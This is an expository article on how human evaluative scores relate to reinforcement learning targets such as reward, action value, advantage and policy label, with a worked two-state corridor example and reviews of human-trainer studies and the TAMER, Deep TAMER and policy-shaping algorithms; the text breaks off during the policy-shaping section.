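# What human scores measure and what reinforcement learning algorithms take them to mean

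## What can a person's score stand for in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In a board game, a programmer can write down the rule that produces the reward, but for many other tasks nobody can. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep their things and which of its habits annoy them. They remark that writing a valid reward rule for a real-world problem is often as hard as solving the problem itself. A person can instead watch the system and judge what it does. Researchers have trained robots this way, and more recently language models.

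A person's judgement reaches the learning algorithm as a number, or as something an engineer can turn into one. That number could measure any of several quantities in reinforcement learning, and each needs to be treated differently. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) count interpreting human feedback correctly among the main challenges of learning from it, because the interpretation determines how the feedback changes the system's behaviour.

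### States, rewards and values

A state is a situation in which the system has to act, and an action is one of the things it can do there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The one-step reward R(s,a) is the payoff of taking action a in state s, not counting later consequences. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the state as a sufficient summary of the past.

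The return is the sum of rewards over time, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours early rewards over late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the end of a 15-step route and 0.84 at the end of a 17-step route, so the system has a slight reason to take the shorter route. With γ = 0, the system is myopic and counts only the immediate reward. One can also think of 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

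Three further quantities look ahead. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference between them, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

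V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V is the average of Q under the policy, so the advantages in any state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average to zero. If some of the actions the policy takes are better than average, others must be worse.

A star marks the values of an optimal policy, which is a policy whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. An optimal policy's value in a state equals the value of the best action there, V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a). *Smoothing Advantage Learning* (2022) defines the optimal advantage as A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

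### Binary labels, graded scores and comparisons

An evaluation is any judgement a person gives on a system's behaviour. Giving one requires less skill than giving a demonstration because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the trainer has to judge the task accurately but need not be an expert at performing it. An evaluation also carries less information than a correction, which specifies the action the system should have taken.

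A binary label has two possible values, such as good and bad. A graded score, which much of the literature calls scalar feedback, lies on a scale of more than two values, such as 0 to 10. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) list systems that accept any number from −1 to 1, only −1 or 1, or the words "correct" and "wrong", and one system that accepts words of praise but not words of blame. People have given this feedback by button, speech and gesture, and in some experiments through recordings of brain activity. In a comparison, a person says which of two behaviours is better without giving either a number.

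Whatever form a person's judgement takes, it may cover one action or a stretch of them. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm with feedback that a teacher gave through a switch. Every step counted as good except while the teacher had the switch flipped, when every step was labelled 0. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes earlier systems in which the teacher gives a single numeric score to a whole trajectory, a complete run of states and actions. Comparisons mostly cover stretches too. In the work that Zhang and colleagues survey, people choose between two clips of one or two seconds, because someone watching a simulated body with many joints can hardly tell whether one small movement helped.

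Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for methods in which people's judgements train a reward model, a learned function that predicts evaluations and then supplies the reward in training. Metz and colleagues observe that pairwise comparisons have become so common in RLHF that people often use the term as a synonym for learning from preferences.

### What a training target is

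An algorithm treats a person's score as an estimate of some quantity, called the training target. Suppose a trainer watches a robot take one step and gives it 8 out of 10.

As a one-step reward, the 8 is the payoff for that step only. The algorithm still has to learn where the step leads and combine the 8 with later scores in a discounted total. As an action value, the 8 is a forecast that this total will come to about 8 if the robot acts well from here on. Because the forecast already includes later consequences, the algorithm can pick the action with the highest score in each state. As an advantage, the 8 measures how much better the step is than what the robot usually does in that situation, so the algorithm should make the step more probable. As a policy label, which marks whether an action is the one the trainer wants in that state, the 8 becomes a "yes". The missing two points might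 express some doubt on the trainer's part, or might mean nothing.

An advantage also needs a zero point, which a scale from 0 to 10 does not supply. If the designer decides that 5 means "about as good as usual", the 8 becomes +3. If the designer uses the raw score as the advantage, even a 1 out of 10 counts as better than usual.

Existing algorithms interpret a person's score differently. According to *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, TAMER treats it as Q*, COACH as an advantage, and policy shaping as a label for whether the action is optimal. One argument favors all three interpretations over treating the score as an ordinary reward. Chisari and colleagues hold that a human evaluation, unlike a standard reward, already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, because the teacher knows the task and can anticipate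 them. If they are right, an algorithm that adds up such scores over time counts those consequences twice. But trainers may not all judge this way. Zhang and colleagues note that the nature of the feedback may vary across tasks and trainers, and that instructions to the trainer can change it.

The arithmetic the algorithm performs on the number determines the training target, whatever the designers call it. Najar and Chetouani mention 1994 work by Dorigo and Colombetti that used the language of reinforcement throughout but set the discount factor γ to zero. With γ = 0, the second term in the formula for Q disappears, so Q(s,a) equals R(s,a) and the trainer's "reinforcement" acts as an action value.

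A comparison also needs a training target, since the algorithm has to assume that some quantity is larger in the winning clip. In the approach Zhang and colleagues describe, this quantity is the total reward over the clip. Another candidate is negative regret, where regret is how far the clip falls short of optimal decisions.

### A corridor with two states

These quantities can differ even in a very small problem. A corridor has two states, s1 and s2, followed by a goal that ends the episode. The action *forward* moves the system one step towards the goal. The action *back* moves it from s2 to s1 and does nothing in s1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, every other step earns 0, and γ = 0.9.

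The optimal values follow by working backwards from the goal, after which there is nothing more to earn:

Q*(s2, forward) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, so V*(s2) = 10

Q*(s1, forward) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so V*(s1) = 9

Q*(s1, back) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Q*(s2, back) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

*Back* cannot be the best action in s1, because it leaves the system in the same state with a tenth of the value lost. The two values for *back* are high because Q* is calculated assuming optimal play after the mistake, so the system wastes only a move or two before walking to the goal. Subtracting V* gives the optimal advantages. In s1, they are 9 − 9 = 0 for the best action and 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 for *back*. In s2, they are 10 − 10 = 0 for the best action and 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 for *back*.

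For a beginner that picks *forward* and *back* with equal probability, the two state values depend on each other:

V(s1) = ½ × 0.9 V(s2) + ½ × 0.9 V(s1)

V(s2) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 V(s1)

The first equation gives V(s1) = (0.45 / 0.55) V(s2). Substituting this into the second gives V(s2) ≈ 7.91 and V(s1) ≈ 6.47. *Forward* in s1 is worth 0.9 × 7.91 ≈ 7.12, which is 0.65 above the random policy's average there. *Forward* in s2 is worth 10, which is 2.09 above the average there. *Back* leads to s1 from either state, so it is worth 0.9 × 6.47 ≈ 5.83 in both. Since both actions are equally likely, *back* is below each state's average by the same amount that *forward* is above it.

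| Training target | s1, forward | s1, back | s2, forward | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Optimal action value Q* | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Optimal advantage A* | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Advantage over the random policy | +0.65 | −0.65 | +2.09 | −2.09 |
| Policy label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

**Both actions in s1 earn a one-step reward of 0, although only one of them leads to the goal.** A trainer whose scores measured R would have to give the system the same score for bumping against the end of the corridor as for setting off in the right direction. An algorithm can still learn the difference from R by carrying value backwards from the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* works through a similar case, a row of three cells with a payoff of 1 at one end and γ = 0.9. The learner discovers in the first episode that the last move is worth 1, in the second that the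 move before it is worth 0.9, and in the third that the one before that is worth 0.81. Learning the difference this way takes repeated experience, whereas the values in the other four rows of the table differ between the actions in s1 from the start.

**Q*, the advantages and the policy label all rank the actions within a state in the same order, but they compare actions across states differently.** An advantage is an action value minus V(s), and V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it changes neither the order of those actions nor the gaps between them. The subtraction does change how actions in different states compare. By Q*, *forward* in s2 is better than *forward* in s1 because the goal is nearer, but A* and the policy label rate the two equally because each is the best action in its state. *Back* has the same Q* in both states, but A* makes it twice as bad in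 s2, where the system had a payoff of 10 within reach.

The contrast is clearer in a longer corridor. Four steps from the goal, *forward* is the best action, with a Q* of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. One step from the goal, stepping back is a mistake, yet its Q* is 8.1. A trainer who scores long-run prospects should therefore give the mistake more points than the best action, while a trainer who scores the quality of decisions should do the reverse. An algorithm that only compares actions within one state would behave the same with either trainer, but one that adds up scores along a path would not.

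**The advantage changes as the policy improves, while R and Q* stay fixed.** The corridor shows how far it can move. Here is the advantage of each decision over five policies, in order of how much return each policy earns from s1:

| Current policy | V(s1) | s1, forward | s1, back | s2, forward | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always back | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Back in s1, forward in s2 | 0 | +9 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
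| Random | 6.47 | +0.65 | −0.65 | +2.09 | −2.09 |
| Forward with probability 0.9 | 8.71 | +0.10 | −0.87 | +0.22 | −1.95 |
| Always forward | 9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

If the system always steps back, going *forward* in s1 has no advantage, because the system would undo the step on its next move. Once the system has learned to go forward from s2, the same step is worth 9 more than its usual behaviour. When it has learned the whole task, the advantage is zero again, because the step has become its usual behaviour. The first row is identical to the one-step reward, so the two targets cannot be told apart when the learner is bad enough.

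The agreement between advantage and policy label also depends on there being only two actions. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, consider a state with three actions, of which the third is best and the first worst. If the action values are 2, 6 and 9, the middling action has an advantage of about +4 while the system almost always picks the worst action, because the average value is then about 2. After the system has switched to the best action, the average is about 9 and the middling action's advantage is about −3. The policy label for that action is 0 throughout. A trainer who praises it early and scolds it later is therefore consistent if the scores are read as advantages, but not if they are read as policy labels. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extends the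 point beyond human trainers to any signal that someone defines relative to the learner's current competence, which is closer to an advantage than to a stationary reward.

Each target therefore requires the trainer to know something different. To report R in the corridor, the trainer needs to know only the reward for each move. To report Q*, the trainer must foresee the best continuation and discount it properly. To give a policy label, the trainer only has to recognise the right move. To report an exact advantage, the trainer must know the system's current policy, which the corridor does not show. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know it, and that in practice people estimate the policy by watching what the learner does.

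## How do people score a learner they are trying to teach?

Several early systems let a person set the reward and passed it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested those systems' assumption that people's rewards mean what the algorithm takes them to mean. The researchers asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that treats each reward as applying to a single step and uses it to estimate the value of actions. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. Clicking on an object at the same time marked the reward as being about that object. The researchers recorded these marks, but the algorithm ignored them.

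All but one of the participants taught the robot the task, so their rewards were usable. They were not, however, what Q-learning assumes.

### Praise, and rewards for the next action

The instructions described the messages as feedback, which implies a comment on something the robot has done. But for eight people, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object were about the one the robot had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at cases where the robot was facing the shelf and someone praised an empty bowl or tray there. No correct step in the recipe ends that way, so the praise cannot be for anything the robot has achieved and must mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind.

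No training target fits such a reward, because the one-step reward, the action value, the advantage and the policy label all describe the action just taken. An algorithm built on any of them therefore credits the praise to the wrong action. Many participants stopped using object rewards once they noticed that clicking on an object made no difference. An ordinary reward doesn't show what the person had in mind, so it is unknown whether they kept trying to steer the robot with ordinary rewards.

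People also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counts against reading the rewards as the optimal advantage A*, which is never above zero, unless the designer shifts the scale. It also counts against reading them as policy labels, unless people let many mistakes pass without comment. The advantage over the robot's current policy is harder to rule out. Advantages average zero in each state, but most can still be positive if the negative ones are larger, and the percentage Thomaz and colleagues reported reflects only the signs of the rewards, not their sizes.

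The excess of praise has two proposed explanations. People may have been encouraging the robot, in which case part of the score does not measure the quality of the action. Or they may have stopped punishing it because a Q-learning robot does not visibly react to punishment.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the job. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. A trainer reporting advantages would give smaller rewards as the robot improved, but could still give them more often, so the rise does not show whether participants were reporting advantages.

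### The same step after good and bad behaviour

A trainer who reports advantages should praise a mediocre step by a poor learner and scold the same step by a good one. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green cells, and scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats), with "do nothing" at zero.

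The researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that run, which was identical in all three groups.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Sign of the advantage |
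|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

The change of sign is evidence against interpreting the scores as the one-step reward, Q*, A* or the policy label, because none of these depends on what the learner did before. The action value under the dog's current policy does depend on earlier behaviour, but it changes in the opposite direction from the scores. A good dog would get more reward from its position after the step than a bad dog would, so its score should be higher.

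The advantage has the same sign as people's scores for the bad dog and the good dog. It matches less well for the alright dog, whose detour was its usual behaviour and should have scored about zero. People gave that dog the lowest mean score of all, although the difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were punishing it for making the same detour a third time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people score relative to recent behaviour more strongly than the claim that their scores are advantages. The participants had also been told how good their dog was and had seen examples, whereas a trainer normally has to work this out.

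People can judge a learner's current skill rather well, at least in a small task. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 37 participants trained a virtual dog over eight simulated days to follow a path round a garden to a house. The dog was programmed to improve whatever they did. Participants rated its ability every day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the dog would choose correctly. Their ratings of its daily improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. An overall impression of skill still contains less information than the full policy, which is needed to calculate an exact advantage.

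The same experiment and a longer version with 41 people show how praise changes once the learner has nothing left to learn. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with "praise" at 0.5. In the longer version, the dog walked the path perfectly for seven days in a row. Rewards for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day but were still 0.43 on the day after the perfect run. Praise should have vanished by then if people were reporting advantages, and should not have fallen at all if they were giving policy labels. The result was somewhere in between, though boredom could also produce a slow decline.

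### Reward as a message

Ho and colleagues were mainly interested in a different contrast, between two ways a teacher can use rewards. The teacher can give rewards for the learner to collect, which is the assumption behind algorithms that treat scores as one-step rewards. Or the teacher can use rewards to signal that an action was right, expecting the learner to infer the desired behaviour. The two methods look the same for a single choice, such as pressing one lever, but they can differ on a path with several steps. If the teacher praises every correct step, a learner may earn more by walking in circles than by reaching the destination.

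In their first experiment, 39 people scored 24 isolated steps on a grid of nine tiles, each taken by a different dog. Thirty-six of the participants gave scores that would reward a dog for going round in a circle. This count did not depend on treating a biscuit as exactly twice as good as praise. For the longer circuits, the researchers had asked each participant questions such as whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback at all, and they used the answers to decide whether a circuit was rewarding overall.

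A follow-up with 80 participants gave 40 people a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other 40 a scale of words only. The scores rewarded circling for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. Separating the scales addressed a possible objection that people are confused by a scale that mixes incentives, such as a shock, with messages, such as "bad dog".

Ho and colleagues tested whether people would correct their scoring if they saw the harm it did. They had 180 people train dogs that really learned, using six algorithms. Four tried to maximise the sum of the scores, and two treated each score as evidence about the policy the teacher wanted. All six kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the teacher's policy reliably learned the whole task. A simulated teacher that saved its large reward for the house could teach the whole task to all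 six. The participants did not adapt their scoring to the dogs that maximised reward, and gave them no less praise for steps along the path than they gave the others. The result held with another 180 people when the dogs stopped making random moves, and again when the learners appeared as preschool children.

These results are strong evidence against reading a score as a one-step reward in an ordinary sum. They also fit poorly with reading scores as exact advantages. In the two-state corridor, the advantages under the random policy are +0.65 for stepping forward from s1 and −2.09 for stepping back from s2, a total of −1.44 for the round trip. Teachers who reported these numbers would punish the step back more than they rewarded the step forward, and most participants in the first experiment did not.

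It is less clear what people were doing instead. When the researchers grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of scores, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished the rest, as a policy label requires. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Eleven of those 16 mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so most had understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later.

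That pattern contradicts the reading of scores as policy labels. It fits an action value, since walking back along the path adds only a little time, and it also fits an advantage measured against a dog that usually tramples the flowers. The live experiments cannot distinguish these two readings, because none of the six algorithms treated a score as an advantage or as a direct report of Q*.

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. That expectation would make little sense if punishment worked only through the harm it does.

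### What silence means

If a score is a message, giving no score may be one too. When a trainer rewards every correct action and ignores mistakes, the absence of a reward suggests that the action was wrong, whereas when a trainer only punishes mistakes, the absence of punishment suggests that it was right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin and colleagues, 2014) introduced two algorithms that take this into account. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the full model and the user studies.

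Their task was to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the edge of the screen. After each move the trainer could reward, punish or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues called a trainer "balanced" if both correct and incorrect actions drew explicit feedback more than half the time, and "reward-focused" or "punishment-focused" if only one kind did. In two studies with volunteers, 105 people completed at least one training session:

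| Strategy | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 |
| Reward-focused | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 |
| Inactive | 3 |

The researchers recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is standard advice. The mix was quite different in three studies on Mechanical Turk, where 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. Trainers who mostly punished were rare in all the studies.

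The model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. Having judged it correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊, and having judged it wrong, with probability μ₋. The probability of each response is then:

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
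| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.14 and after a wrong one with probability 0.86. If the learner's estimate that an action is right starts at 50%, one silence should lower it to 14%. With a punishment-focused trainer, for whom the two μ values are swapped, silence should raise the estimate to 86%. With a balanced trainer, for whom μ₊ = μ₋, it should leave the estimate unchanged. An explicit reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whichever strategy the trainer follows, because the factor 1 − μ₊ cancels.

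SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) applies this model with a strategy fixed in advance, while I-SABL infers the strategy from the trainer's past responses. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that assumed balanced trainers and so learned nothing from silence. In the first study, that same version of SABL reached 53%, while two algorithms that averaged rewards of +1 and −1 reached 17% and 19%. Learning from silence cannot explain this earlier gap, because SABL ignored silence there too. The gap must come from other differences, such as SABL's use of only the last response to each action.

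An algorithm that assumes the wrong training strategy can do worse than one that ignores silence. With simulated reward-focused trainers in a larger grid, I-SABL identified the intended policy after about 69 steps, and the balanced version of SABL did so after about 153. A version that assumed a punishment-focused trainer failed in most runs because it treated silence after a mistake as approval.

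Loftin and colleagues' results support treating explicit feedback as evidence for a policy label, and they count against any algorithm that gives silence the same value for every trainer. The results don't distinguish the policy label from the other targets, because the dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared. Q was therefore the one-step reward plus a constant, and every target picked out the same best action. Trainers also had only one strength of reward and one of punishment. The model assumes that the meaning of silence stays fixed during training, but it changed for some people. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some as the dog improved, which resembles the fading praise that an advantage implies.

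*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that is also relevant to silence. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave it a thumbs up or down for how well it kept its distance from others in the workshop. The system asked 21 of them for a judgement after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 gave judgements whenever they liked.

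People who volunteered their feedback gave fewer judgements than people who were asked for it (5.2 on average against 9.2), and a smaller share of them were positive (78% against 93%). Their judgements also more closely matched their answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The timing of a judgement therefore affects what it measures, and requiring people to respond may mostly add polite approval. Coroiu and colleagues suggest two other possible causes of the more positive feedback. The request came just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. It also asked whether the distance was "sufficient", which was always true in the sense that the robot stopped before any collision.

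The study provides little evidence about training targets, since the robot learned nothing and the question was about safety rather than the value of an action. It also excluded four people who gave no feedback, though their silence might have been informative for an algorithm like I-SABL.

### Partial credit for a wrong answer

A scale with many points raises a further problem, because people who agree on the right answer may disagree about how bad the wrong ones are. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Every board had 12 cards and exactly one set. The robot followed a script of failed attempts before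 it found the set, and participants knew that it would not learn during the session.

A failed attempt can be nearly right in two ways. It may include one or two of the cards that belong to the set, or its three cards may obey the rule on some of the four features. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each person's scores, using the number of correct cards and the number of features that obeyed the rule. For seven people, only the feature count had a statistically significant weight. For nine, only the card count did, and for the remaining 20, both did. With just 34 scores per person, a weight that isn't significant may still be nonzero. On average, the regressions explained 84% of the variance in a person's scores, although near-perfect marks for finding the set will have raised that figure.

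These scores are hard to reconcile with a yes-or-no policy label, because everyone gave some failures more points than others. They also do not match the exact value-based targets if only finding the set counts. A wrong selection leaves the board unchanged, so choosing two correct cards out of three brings the robot no closer to a payoff than choosing none. Every wrong selection on a board therefore has the same one-step reward, action value and advantage. People seem to have graded how close the robot's answer was, which makes sense as teaching but is a different quantity. An algorithm could treat closeness as a one-step reward that the trainer has invented, but the experiment cannot show whether participants thought of it that way.

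To see whether the differences matter, the researchers used each person's regression to score attempts on 10 million simulated boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. They tested each network on 1,000 new boards, counting how often the selection it scored highest was the true set. Accuracy ranged from 3.2% to 100%, with a mean of 62.9%. Picking three of eight cards at random would succeed about 1.8% of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing.

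A score that rises with either the number of rules met or the number of correct cards is still highest for the true set. **Teachers can therefore agree on the best action and still differ enormously in how well their scores train a model.** Georgiou and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the three groups, so we can't tell from their results which kind of partial credit works best. The number of rules met might be easier to learn, because it depends only on the three chosen cards, while counting correct cards requires finding the set first. Neither knowing about machine learning nor having played Set before made someone a significantly better teacher.

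## How do TAMER, policy shaping and COACH each read a score?

No training target fits people's scores exactly, so the designer of an algorithm has to choose one and accept some error. TAMER, policy shaping and COACH use three different targets. In all three, a person watches the system act and sends judgements. TAMER stores a prediction of the score, policy shaping stores a count of labels, and COACH stores only the policy, which each score adjusts slightly.

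### TAMER: predicting the score

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, or sends any other signal that an engineer can turn into a positive or negative number h. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has in mind a function H(s,a), which gives the score that action a deserves in state s. The algorithm learns an estimate, Ĥ(s,a), by supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers, in this case the trainer's scores.

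At each step, the system takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state. If the trainer then sends a score, the estimate for that action moves part of the way towards it. With a separate entry for every state and action, the update is:

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α × (h − Ĥ(s,a))

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. If the trainer sends no score, the estimate doesn't change, because the trainer may have stopped watching or may be satisfied. The score is the target for the estimate, so both its sign and its size matter. If an action's estimate is +3, a score of +1 lowers it, even though the trainer meant the score as praise.

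Later scores play no part in this update because, Knox and Stone argue, the trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account. Chisari and colleagues later gave the same reason. Knox and Stone also found that the system usually didn't need random exploration. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's estimated score eventually falls below that of some alternative, which the system then tries.

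Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and it cleared an average of 65.89 lines in its third game. In the researchers' own trials, Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a programmed reward, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve TAMER further.

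Another 19 people used TAMER for Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. On average, their cars did better than a Sarsa learner tuned for quick results. They also did better than a Sarsa learner tuned for 20 episodes, but only for the first five episodes. In both tasks, human scores sped up learning but did not raise the level a system could eventually reach.

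### Is H the same thing as Q*?

MacGlashan and colleagues describe a score in TAMER as an example of the reward function, but add that it may be interpreted as an example of Q*. The algorithm's behaviour is compatible with both descriptions. It picks the action with the highest predicted score and ignores everything that follows, which is short-sighted if the scores are one-step rewards but optimal if they are Q* values. Bahrpeyma puts TAMER among the methods that replace the reward function, which describes how TAMER uses the scores but not what they measure.

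Knox and Stone require only that Ĥ rank the actions in each state in the same order as H. They do not claim that H equals Q*, and their algorithm doesn't need it to. In the two-state corridor, a TAMER learner that had learned Q*, the optimal advantage A* or the policy labels would go forward in both states. If it had learned the one-step reward instead, it would have no basis for choosing an action in s1, because both actions there earn 0.

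There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with the comparison. Any function H is the optimal action value for *some* reward function, which one can find by turning the formula for Q* around:

R_H(s,a) = H(s,a) − γ × (expected highest H in the next state)

Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives 1 for *forward* and 0 for *back*. With γ = 0.9, these scores are Q* for a task whose rewards are 0.1 for going forward from s1, 1 for reaching the goal, and −0.9 for every step back. They are not Q* for the corridor's actual reward. The claim that H is Q* is therefore meaningful only if someone has specified the reward independently of the scores.

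People's scores also change with the learner's past behaviour, whereas Q* does not. In 2009, Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the system improved, although they had not tested this. They recommended a learning method that could adapt to changing scores.

### Late scores and Deep TAMER

In Mountain Car, the system acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer reacted and pressed a key, the action being scored was several steps in the past. Knox and Stone handled this by assuming a probability distribution for the delay. Each recent action gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

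For Mountain Car, TAMER assumes that the delay between a step and the key press that scores it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that quickly. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press, so it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window and gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. TAMER compares the score with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these steps and changes the model in proportion to the credits.

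*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network so that the system could learn from images. The image-processing layers first learned, without human feedback, to compress two frames of a video game (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers. The system also stored every score with the actions it might refer to, so the network could learn from a score many times, whereas TAMER used each one once.

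Deep TAMER also changed how a score applies to several actions. Suppose two actions share credit equally for a score of 1, and the model currently predicts 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average prediction is already 1, so the original TAMER changes neither prediction. Deep TAMER compares the score with each prediction separately, so it lowers the first and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what a trainer means by a score.

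Nine people each used Deep TAMER to train a system for 15 minutes on the Atari game Bowling. After seven minutes, the systems' average score passed the trainers' average, and six of the nine people ended up with a system that bowled better than they did. Another nine people using the original TAMER on the same images failed to train a useful policy. The two methods differ in their network, how they reuse scores and how they assign credit, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

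A smaller comparison in the same work gives better evidence of what the scores meant. The system learned better when the researchers allowed for delays of up to four seconds than when they used a distribution suggested for TAMER that favours short delays. The trainers had tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, so they were scoring an outcome they had seen. Knox and Stone's argument for ignoring later scores relies on the trainer's foresight, but a trainer who can wait for the result needs much less foresight.

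### Policy shaping: counting labels

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats an evaluation as a statement about which action is best. After an action, the trainer may label it "right" or "wrong". The researchers assume that the trainer knows the right answer but that the label reaching the algorithm is correct only with probability C. For each action in each state, their algorithm, Advise, keeps one number, Δ, which is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

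The formula for turning Δ into a probability comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action has received m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is C^m × (1−C)^n. If it is wrong, the probability is (1−C)^m × C^n. Starting from even odds and cancelling the common factors leaves only the difference Δ = m − n:

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

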